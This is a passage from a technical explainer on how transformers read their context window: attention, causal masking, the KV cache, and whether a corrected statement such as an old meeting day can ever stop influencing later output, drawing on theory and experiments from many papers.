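# Can a transformer forget what it has read? Earlier text in the context window and what it takes to undo its influence

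## How a transformer reads its context

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given piece of text, how probable each possible next piece is. A program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation. During a conversation a transformer has only the text so far to go on, so a wrong statement near the top can still affect an answer many pages later. Two sentences are enough to show how:

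> The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: the meeting is on Monday.

A colleague told that an appointment had moved from Thursday to Monday would note the new day and disregard the old one, but a transformer has no step that removes "Thursday" from what it has read.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If every word and punctuation mark in the example gets its own token, there are 14 tokens, with "Thursday" the fifth and "Monday" the thirteenth. The context window is the sequence of tokens that a model can take into account when it computes the next one. Its size is limited, with a maximum of up to a million tokens for current Claude models, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*. Besides what the user types, the window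 holds the developer's standing instructions, any tool definitions, documents and images, and the model's own earlier answers.

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers from a table that the model learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) used lists of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Gemma 3-4B, a small recent model from Google, uses 2,560 numbers per token and 34 layers. Every layer takes in and puts out one list per token, and a token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the state it received, so the hidden state of "Thursday" after layer 20 is its starting list plus the changes from the first 20 layers.

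A layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which works on each token's state separately. The other is attention, and only there does information pass from one token to another. Any effect that "Thursday" has on the processing of other tokens therefore runs through attention. (Attention on its own takes little account of word order, so the model also works a signal for each token's position into the numbers.)

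### Attention with four tokens

An attention layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices of learned weights to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token's query and the other tokens' keys determine how much the token takes from each of their values.

For one token the calculation goes like this. The model multiplies its query with the key of each visible token, number by number, and adds up the products; the sum is that token's score. It divides every score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights. Finally the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,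 the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. They suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress.

Suppose someone adds "So the meeting is on" to the example, and the model has to compute the next token. Attention at the last "on" combines information from the context. To keep the sum short, we include only four tokens, with $d_k=4$ and invented numbers. The query of "on" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

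| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| Correction | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | (0, 0) |
| Monday | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | (0, 1) |
| on | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.24, 0.64). In this toy example, the first number represents Thursday and the second represents Monday, though real values have no such labels. The output therefore represents mostly Monday, with a smaller contribution from Thursday. Removing "Thursday" from the table raises the weight of "Monday" to 0.84 and changes the output to (0, 0.84). The superseded day was both adding its own value to the output and reducing the weight of the correct day. Softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, though some attention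 designs use functions that can give exactly zero.

A real layer does this many times in parallel. The 2017 model had eight "heads" per layer, each with its own matrices, so one head can put nearly all its weight on "Monday" while another spreads its weight over many tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by one more matrix and applies another softmax to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

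### The causal mask

In the models behind today's chat products, a token gathers information from itself and from earlier tokens, never from later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula with the extra term that enforces this:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here $M$, the causal mask, is minus infinity where a token would attend to a later one, and zero elsewhere. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, and without the mask it would copy that token from the input.

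At the first layer, the state of "Thursday" depends on the first five tokens of the text. At the second, it depends on the first-layer states of those same tokens, and so on to the top. Every hidden state of "Thursday" is therefore a function of "The meeting is on Thursday" and nothing after it. The correction does not change those states. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) makes the same point about sentences whose opening words mislead the reader. The correction is represented in the states of later tokens, which the model computes using layers that can attend to "Thursday".

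This one-way arrangement can measurably reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with a causal mask the same reading-comprehension questions in two orders. With the passage first, then the question and the answer options, the models got 69.3% right on average. With the passage last, they got 54.5%, close to their score with no passage. Models that read in both directions, such as BERT, showed almost no gap. The causal models did worse with the passage last because they computed the options' states before reading any of the passage. They had not lost track of the options, since they could still repeat them accurately. When Ok and Lee replaced those states with ones computed with the passage first, accuracy rose by 6 points, which is good evidence that the states themselves caused the problem.

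Those were small models (at most 9 billion parameters), and the handicap can be partly overcome. Letting them reason in writing before they answered cut the gap by about half, because the new tokens came after both the passage and the options and could draw on both. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses the same fact in a cruder way, by entering the whole prompt twice so that the model can draw on the full first copy when it computes each token of the second. Without reasoning, this beat the single prompt in 47 of 70 tests on well-known commercial models and lost in none; with reasoning, it made little difference. Later text can compensate for earlier states but can't change them, so the first copy's states stay as they were.

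### Prefill, generation and the KV cache

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and generation. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes both in a survey of how companies run these systems. In prefill, the model processes the given text, many tokens at once, and stores every token's key and value at each layer in the KV cache. In generation, it produces one token per step. At each layer, it compares the newest token's query with all the cached keys, takes a weighted sum of the cached values, and adds one new key and value to the cache. The model can safely reuse the old entries because the mask keeps later tokens from changing earlier states, so the keys and values computed from those states don't change either.

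A model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each caches 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a context of 128,000 tokens. If the model then writes 32,000 tokens, it reads about 1.5 petabytes from the cache in total, because generating each token requires reading the entries for all earlier ones.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cache holds no information beyond what the text and the model's weights determine. Keys and values are computed from the hidden states by fixed arithmetic, and the hidden states are computed from the text and the weights. The researchers had six models of up to 4 billion parameters generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and got the same tokens each time. The cache saves the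 model from repeating this computation, and if it is deleted but the transcript is kept, the model will rebuild the same keys and values.

### Weights, context and outside stores

Information that shapes an answer can come from the weights, the context or a store outside the model. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that Thursday is a day of the week, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. The date of this particular meeting is in the context, both as tokens and as the states computed from them. Anthropic likens the context to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on.

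Outside stores are files, databases, saved chat logs and the memory features of some products. Their contents don't affect a model's output until a program copies them into the context. This is easy to miss in a chat window, because text can leave the context and later return. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that, on paid plans with code execution switched on, the app summarises older messages when a conversation nears the context limit but keeps the full chat history where Claude can still consult it.

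The model keeps nothing of a conversation once a call ends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless" by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can write Claude's earlier replies in that history by hand, and the network processes them like any other text. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Its service can store a conversation and attach it to the next request automatically, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input because they are in the model's context.

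Providers often keep the cache for a while. Under Anthropic's *Prompt caching* terms, a cached opening lasts five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price, and each use renews it. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours on its recent models. Reuse works only if the new request begins with exactly the same text, again because the mask makes a token's state depend on everything before it and nothing after. Adding a message at the end therefore leaves the cache valid, but changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in the first sentence invalidates every entry from that word onward. When a cache entry expires, the conversation stays intact because the next request includes the transcript, and prefill computes the states again.

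### Can the effect of "Thursday" be undone?

After the correction, the context contains both days. The correction did not change the states of "Thursday", and the model could attend to "Thursday" when it computed the states of all nine tokens after it. Experiments are needed to tell whether this affects the answer. In 8 of the 9 models that Ding tested, a value that a later sentence had corrected still pulled the predictions towards it.

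An unwanted effect of this kind is called context contamination, and it is judged by comparison with what the model would have written without the earlier text. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task based on this comparison. Given a context that the model has already processed and a passage to remove, the aim is to "make future decoding behave as if that span had never appeared". A model that correctly answers "Monday" can still fall short of this aim if it gives "Thursday" a higher probability than it would have if no one had mentioned Thursday.

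The comparison requires removing both the first sentence and the word "Correction". If only the first sentence is removed, the remaining text is "Correction: the meeting is on Monday", from which a reader can still infer that someone gave a different day earlier.

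## Does everything in the context influence every later token?

Softmax gives every visible token an attention weight above zero. Whether everything in the context therefore influences every later token depends on what "influence" means and on several steps between an attention weight and a written word. If it does, no correction could ever fully undo "Thursday".

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test compares the model's next-token probabilities in the full context with those in a context that never held the passage. If the probabilities differ, the passage had an influence, and the size of the difference measures it. For the meeting example, one would run the model on the full text followed by "So the meeting is on", run it again on "The meeting is on Monday. So the meeting is on", and compare the probability of "Thursday".

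Deleting text also shortens the context, though. Without the six tokens of the first sentence and the two of "Correction:", every later token moves eight positions earlier and softmax distributes attention among eight fewer tokens. Any eight tokens would have shifted the positions and taken some attention, whatever they meant. A control run can separate the effect of content from the effect of length by replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length. "The sky over town is blue today." has eight tokens and keeps "Monday" in thirteenth place. The difference between the Thursday run and the sky run is due to content, and the difference between the sky run and the short run is due to the mere presence of eight more tokens.

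In the four-token table from the previous section, deleting "Thursday" raised the weight of "Monday" from 0.64 to 0.84. Replacing "Thursday" with a neutral word that has a score of zero raises it to 0.81 instead. So about 0.17 of the 0.20 increase came from removing the high score of "Thursday", and about 0.03 came from removing the token itself.

It is hard to settle what counts as neutral text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reported that length by itself lowers performance, using padding made of whitespace and padding that the model could not attend to. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested that conclusion by placing one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in other text and asking for the code. The length and the statement's position stayed fixed while the surrounding text varied. On Qwen2.5-1.5B,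 a small model from Alibaba, 32,000 tokens of random numbers made the right answer only 0.4% less probable in the median trial. Hiding the same numbers from attention, while still counting their positions, made it 3.3 times less probable. Statements of the same form as the original statement, some of which gave the river a different code, made it about 117 times less probable.

The masked filler did more harm than the visible filler, so masking can't isolate the effect of length. Liu attributes the harm to long gaps in the position numbers, which did not occur in training. Whitespace is also a poor control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of it cut the same model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text cut it to 57.5%. Even neutral text can do harm, since OLMo-2-1B, another small model, gave the right code about 1.8 times less probability after 2,048 tokens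 of it.

Two other experiments vary content and position separately. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) placed irrelevant text before, after or in the middle of a question, and the right answer's score fell by about the same amount each time. The drop also stopped growing at around 50 tokens, which again suggests that content was responsible. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used three fillers for its maths problems: other problems with worked solutions, other problems alone, and Wikipedia and news prose. Using several fillers is sensible because text that is neutral for one question may compete with the answer to another.

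### From an attention weight to a written word

With influence defined this way, the sweeping conclusion turns out to be a chain of four claims:

1. Softmax gives every earlier token a weight above zero.
2. Every later hidden state therefore differs from what it would have been without the passage.
3. The output probabilities therefore differ.
4. The text that the model writes therefore differs.

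Each claim can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Is the weight ever exactly zero?

In exact arithmetic it never is, as long as the model uses standard attention over the whole context. (Some designs restrict attention to a window of recent text or skip most tokens.) Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, put limits on the weight from both sides. If a head attends to $n$ tokens and their scores lie within a range $\delta$ of one another, every attention weight $\alpha$ satisfies

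$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta}\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

Scores here are the numbers that enter softmax, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If 1,000 tokens all have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.001. If one of them instead scores 10 lower than the other 999, its weight is $e^{-10}/(999+e^{-10})$, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is tiny but above zero.

Computers don't use exact arithmetic, so the weight could still round to zero. Programs usually subtract the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, so a token that scores $g$ below the top contributes $e^{-g}$ to the softmax sum. In 32-bit arithmetic this becomes exactly zero once $g$ passes about 104, or about 87 on hardware that treats the smallest numbers as zero. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The widest range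 in any head was 14.78 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 32.74 for the 7-billion one, with averages below 6. Even at 32.74 the exponential is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is well within the 32-bit range.

The weight is therefore still nonzero, but the token's contribution may be lost to rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but only about two to three decimal digits of precision. It can store 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, but between 1 and 2 it can only represent numbers in steps of 1/128, or about 0.008. If the value vectors have entries of around 1 and their weighted sum is between 1 and 2, a token with weight 0.001 shifts the sum by about an eighth of a step, and a token with weight 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ shifts it by about 1/170,000 of a step.

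A shift smaller than one rounding step can still change the output. Attention code commonly adds up the terms in 32 bits and rounds only the result, so a small shift changes that result when the sum lies close enough to a rounding boundary. By this rough estimate, the token with weight 0.001 changes about one output number in eight, and the low-scoring token changes about one in 170,000. A head with 128 output numbers would therefore usually produce exactly the same output with or without the low-scoring token.

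That is for one head, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and so about 131,000 such numbers for each later token. Even if "Thursday" scored 10 below everything else in every head, we would expect an average of 0.8 of those numbers to change per later token, and across a hundred later tokens some change would be nearly certain. The layers above then compute with any changed numbers.

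Real heads also differ greatly in what they attend to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one. Otherwise it puts its weight on the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing. This is a common pattern. On a typical prompt, Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, put almost 80% of its attention on the first token. A head like this nearly always ignores "Thursday", while another head that looks for dates may give it most of its weight. (The same pattern is a warning against reading influence straight off the weights, since the first token gets the most attention and contributes very little.)

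Barbero and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect the state of a later one. The limit is a sum over all the paths through the layers between the two tokens. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it, plus a term that lets a token keep its own state, so the limit is zero only if every path contains a zero. In a six-layer model that reads the example followed by "So the meeting is on", there are 11,628 paths from "Thursday" to the final "on", 462 from "Monday", and one from "on" itself. Most of the products are tiny, so the number of paths doesn't measure influence. But with so many paths, a negligible attention weight in one head is little evidence that the earlier token has no influence.

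### Do the later states differ?

A weight above zero doesn't guarantee a different state. Suppose that a head's output without "Thursday" is $o$, that "Thursday" has the value $v$, and that it gets the weight $w$ when present. The other weights shrink by a factor of $1-w$ to make room, so the output becomes $(1-w)\,o+w\,v$. The change is

$$w\,(v-o)$$

If $v$ equals $o$, adding the token changes nothing in that head, however large its weight. Contributions from different heads could also cancel. Getting from the first claim to the second requires showing that such coincidences don't happen.

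Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final hidden state at their last token. This is what it means for the map from prompts to those states to be injective. The theorem assumes a transformer with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary, a maximum context length, and components that are real-analytic, which means they are very smooth and a power series describes them exactly near every point. It also assumes that training starts from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

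The proof concerns the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts, as a function of the model's parameters. Every component of the model is real-analytic, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

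Next, the proof rules out "zero everywhere" by constructing one set of parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off everything except that token's starting list and its position is enough. If they differ earlier, one attention head can put almost all its weight on the first place where they differ and copy the information there. A randomly initialised model therefore separates the two prompts with probability one. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, it also separates all of them with probability one.

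The last part deals with training. A gradient-descent step is a real-analytic map of the parameters. Except on a set of measure zero, it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it, so it never moves a continuous distribution of parameters onto the thin set where prompts collide.

Because of the causal mask, each token's state is the same as it would be if the prompt ended there. The theorem about the last token therefore applies to every token, and under its assumptions the second claim is true for every token after "Thursday".

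Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, around 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than 10⁻⁶, the distance below which they counted states as equal. Among the four models whose distances they list in detail, the closest pair was about 0.001 apart, in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and distances were much larger in the final layers. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

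They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from hidden states. It works from the first token onward, trying candidates from the vocabulary until one, added to the text recovered so far, reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. The released SipIt code recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison.

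SipIt needs the state of every token in the prompt, so it would recover "Thursday" from the state of "Thursday" itself. Stored states are therefore as sensitive as the text they came from, which is a serious privacy concern. But SipIt's success doesn't show that anyone could recover "Thursday" from the state of a token a thousand places later. The theorem implies that the later state contains the information in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient way to extract it from the last state alone, which they leave to future work.

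### What the theorem leaves out

Real models don't quite satisfy the assumptions. The activation function, the nonlinear part of the feed-forward network, seldom causes a problem, because all 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use real-analytic ones. The proof doesn't cover older designs that use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The survey covered only activation functions, but some models on its list, such as Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V3, also send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, and that hard choice isn't smooth.

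Numerical precision is a deeper problem. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that in finite precision the parameters lie on a finite grid. This grid has measure zero, so an argument that excludes sets of measure zero doesn't strictly apply to it. The theory also doesn't cover clipped updates or low-precision training. For a model in use, the evidence comes from the collision tests, and the theorem explains why to expect their results.

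Quantisation makes the grid coarser by storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the parameters of several models to 8 or 4 bits, and SipIt still recovered every prompt from two 4-bit models. Von Strauss quantised the hidden states instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. These collisions mean that some differences between prompts are lost from the last token's state.

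von Strauss also found that longer prompts had less distance between states per differing token, over lengths from 16 to 512. This sounds like evidence that each token matters less in a long context, but it may be largely an effect of the measure. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so dividing by the number of differences gives a smaller result for longer texts even if their states stay equally far apart.

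The main limitation is that the theorem gives no minimum distance between different states, so they could be almost identical. It also doesn't connect a difference in state to anything the model does.

### How much do the probabilities differ?

Adding the same number to every score leaves softmax's output unchanged. Two different final states therefore give the same probabilities only if the output matrix turns their difference into the same number for every token in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 vocabulary tokens, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. Apart from rounding, the third claim is therefore as well supported as the second. The serious objection is that the difference in probabilities may be too small to matter.

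Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a single token's influence shrinks as the input gets longer. Replacing any token but the last in an $n$-token input changes the final state by at most a constant divided by $n$. The length stays fixed, so this bound concerns the token's content. In a long enough context, each token's attention weight is at most a constant over $n$, so the token can shift other tokens' states only by an amount of that order. Repeating this step across a fixed number of layers increases the constant but leaves the $1/n$ factor unchanged. A recurrent network, which carries a single state from token to token, has no such limit, because one changed symbol can flip its state however long the input is.

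As a result, a fixed transformer of this kind can't make confident predictions about anything that depends on one symbol in a very long input. Hahn's example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer but barely changes the model's final state.

The size of the constant determines whether this matters in practice. In Hahn's proof, it grows exponentially with both the range of scores and the number of layers. For a model with six layers, eight heads per layer, and scores between −5 and 5, the formula gives a constant of more than 10⁶⁰. Dividing that by a million tokens leaves a limit far too loose to restrict anything. The real influence may be far smaller than this limit, but one can't cite the theorem as proof that text fades in a context of ordinary length. Hahn notes that the result is asymptotic, and that for any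 fixed maximum length it is possible to build a transformer that gets every case right.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that even a vanishing influence can decide an answer. They constructed a small transformer that computes parity correctly for inputs of every length. As the input grows, the model's output signal shrinks towards zero, as Hahn's result requires, and its confidence falls. The answer is still correct because the signal stays on the correct side of zero.

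They also found ways to restore the confidence. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a state to a fixed size, can amplify the tiny signal. This avoids Hahn's limit only if the formula omits a small constant that practical implementations add to prevent division by zero.

Their other remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. They tested it on the task of deciding whether a string starts with a one. If the first of 1,000 symbols scores 1 and the other 999 score 0, the first symbol's attention weight is 0.0027. Multiplying the scores by $\log 1000$ raises that weight to 0.50, and with this scaling it stays near one half at any length. Ordinary transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Transformers with the scaled scores got every one right.

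Later theory supports this choice. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which too little scaling makes all tokens' states collapse towards one direction, and too much stops tokens from exchanging information. The critical factor between the two is $\log n$, which helps to explain why Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, scale their scores this way. According to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), a factor of about $\log n$ keeps attention concentrated on a number of tokens that doesn't grow with the context.

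### Does a long context dilute old text?

Without such scaling, softmax has to spread out eventually. Veličković and colleagues showed that no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is the range of scores and $n$ is the number of tokens in the context. This limit falls towards zero as the context grows. At the average range they measured in Gemma 7B, 5.82, no token in a context of 128,000 can get a weight above 0.0026. At the widest range, 32.74, the limit doesn't constrain any weight until the context passes 10¹⁴ tokens. A few sharp heads can therefore still pick out single tokens at any length in use today. But *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the reason retrieval fails over document collections of a million tokens.

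A stale passage won't necessarily lose its influence as the conversation grows, because dilution affects the correction as much as the mistake. In any head, the ratio between the weights of "Thursday" and "Monday" is $e^{s_T-s_M}$, where $s_T$ and $s_M$ are their scores. The rest of the context doesn't appear in this ratio. In the four-token example it is 0.37, and it would still be 0.37 after 100,000 more tokens if the scores stayed the same. The scores might change because the position signal treats distant tokens differently, for example, or because the model scales them with length. Under $\log n$ scaling, a token that scored 1 below "Monday" would have a thousandth of the weight of "Monday" in a context of 1,000 tokens, so scaling would favour the correction if it already had the higher score.

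A single sentence can still have a strong influence in a long context. In Liu's experiment, the models could learn the river's four-digit code only from one statement at a random place in the text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around it, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right code in at least 96% of trials. That statement almost completely determined the answer because the question asked for the code. The filler changed the probability of the right answer by only 0.4%.

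### Representational collapse

Another result seems to contradict the injectivity theorem. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when two prompts are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final states get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. They call this effect representational collapse, and their proof assumes that the position signal fades with distance. Once the gap between the states is smaller than the rounding step, the model can't respond differently to the two prompts. In Gemma 7B, the gap between the states for a row of 1s and the same row with an extra 1 came close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. The gap shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

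The two theorems are compatible because injectivity only requires the distance between states to be nonzero, however small, and it assumes exact arithmetic. The collision tests also fit the pattern of collapse. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama and Mistral were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

In all these cases, the information at risk comes last. In the 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the final element of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row was about 300 elements long. It did much better when asked for the first element of a row of ones that began with a zero. An early token has many paths to the final state, while the last token has only the one through its own position, which helps explain the difference. Collapse is an exception to the claim that every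 difference in the context changes the output, but it is a poor reason to expect old text to fade, since if anything it affects the end of a long, repetitive prompt.

### Do the words change?

The last claim fails most often. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and followed each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, even though the unrelated passages made all the final states different. The differences were wide: in Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 6.2 apart.

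If the program always picks the most probable token, a passage changes the word only when it makes a different token the most probable. Suppose that "Monday" has a probability of 95% with the superseded sentence in the context and 99% without it. The program picks "Monday" either way. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it picks something other than "Monday" 5% of the time with the sentence and 1% of the time without it, a difference of about one draw in 25.

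Small differences add up over a long answer. If the passage moves only 0.1% of the probability at each step, the two runs have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of differing somewhere in 1,000 tokens, even when their random draws are matched to agree as often as possible. From the first different token onwards, the two contexts contain different text, so the answers may drift further apart or say the same thing in other words.

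### Three grades of influence

A passage can influence the hidden states of later tokens, the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, and the words it writes. With standard attention, a passage almost always changes the later hidden states, though checking this requires access to the model's internals. It also nearly always changes the probabilities, but the effect ranges from a fraction of a percent for neutral filler to almost complete control for the one sentence that answers the question. Whether the words change depends on how close the alternatives were in probability and how the program chooses between them.

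A passage can affect the words only by changing their probabilities, and it can change the probabilities only by changing the states, though the words may also differ by chance when they are sampled. A passage can, however, change the states without changing the probabilities, or change the probabilities without changing the words. For example, if someone asks once for the day of a meeting and reads "Monday", the answer doesn't show whether the chance of "Thursday" was one in a million or one in five.

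## How a passage is carried forward by the tokens after it

A passage nearly always changes the states of later tokens, but it can influence an answer by more than one route. A remedy that blocks one route may leave others open.

### Three carriers

Suppose a user writes that the meeting is on Thursday, and the model replies that it will have the agenda ready on Wednesday evening. The user then corrects the day to Monday and later asks when to expect the agenda. "Thursday" can affect the answer in three ways.

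In direct reading, the tokens of the answer attend to "Thursday". In relay through cached states, they attend to tokens in between, such as "Correction" and "Monday", whose keys and values the model computed with "Thursday" in the context. The word "Monday" is the same whether or not the earlier text mentions Thursday, but its entries in the KV cache differ. In relay through written text, the tokens of the answer attend to words the model wrote only because of the passage. For example, the model wrote "Wednesday evening" because the meeting was on Thursday, and those words stay in the transcript even if someone deletes the sentence that prompted them.

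Cached states relay information even between neighbouring words. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Anna Oslo". When "Anna" comes up again, a model can complete it with "Oslo", which it finds because the key of "Oslo" contains information about the token before it. Disrupting this information in Qwen3.5-4B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers, reduced the right word's lead over a wrong one by 1.44 points of raw score. Restoring only the original key recovered 1.42 of those points.

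Over longer stretches, cached states may hold less of the content than this suggests. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports a direct test. The experimenters kept the token about to produce a name from attending to that name's earlier appearance, so the model could recover it only from the surrounding words, and it mostly failed. Those words had helped later tokens find the name but did not store it, except where they stated correct facts about the named entity.

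### What has to be gone?

In the counterfactual test, "without the passage" means something different for each carrier. For direct reading, hiding the passage from the answer is enough. For cached states, the later words can stay, but the model has to recompute their states without the passage. For written text, the tester has to decide whether the later words should stay at all.

| Change to the conversation | Direct reading | Relay through cached states | Relay through written text |
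|---|---|---|---|
| The answer can't attend to the Thursday sentence | closed | open | open |
| No later token can attend to it | closed | closed | open |
| Delete it and recompute the states of the remaining text | closed | closed | open |
| Delete it and have the model write its replies again | closed | closed | closed for the model's words, open for the user's |

Deleting only the Thursday sentence leaves the promise of an agenda on Wednesday without a reason. Deleting everything written because of it also means deleting the word "Correction" and anything else the user would not otherwise have said, but nobody can rerun the user's side of the conversation to find out what that includes.

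Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replayed the same user messages and edited only the model's replies. Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and regenerating the final answer raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations and five models. The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong, so earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as mistakes.

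A second experiment replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all its later replies. Of 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in one message, 151 improved after at least one replacement. That figure overstates the benefit, because a conversation picked for failing will often do better on any second attempt. So for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the experiment also reran the later replies without changing anything. Compared with those reruns, replacing a reply gained 0.085 on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm.

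The effect also appears in models that answer questions about video. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting the model's earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also moves the remaining text to new positions, but that can't explain the improvement, because hiding the replies while keeping every position fixed gave similar gains in the five open models. Planted wrong replies also biased later answers.

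This route can carry more than a single fact. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists formulas reused where they don't apply, false claims repeated as true, and assumptions from an earlier reply that override the user's current request. Written reasoning depends entirely on this route. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as the state that each step of a computation leaves for the next, so altering them changes the rest of the computation.

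### Patching and knockout

Researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell whether it attends to a passage directly or gets the passage's content from the cached states of later tokens. The two main methods are activation patching and attention knockout.

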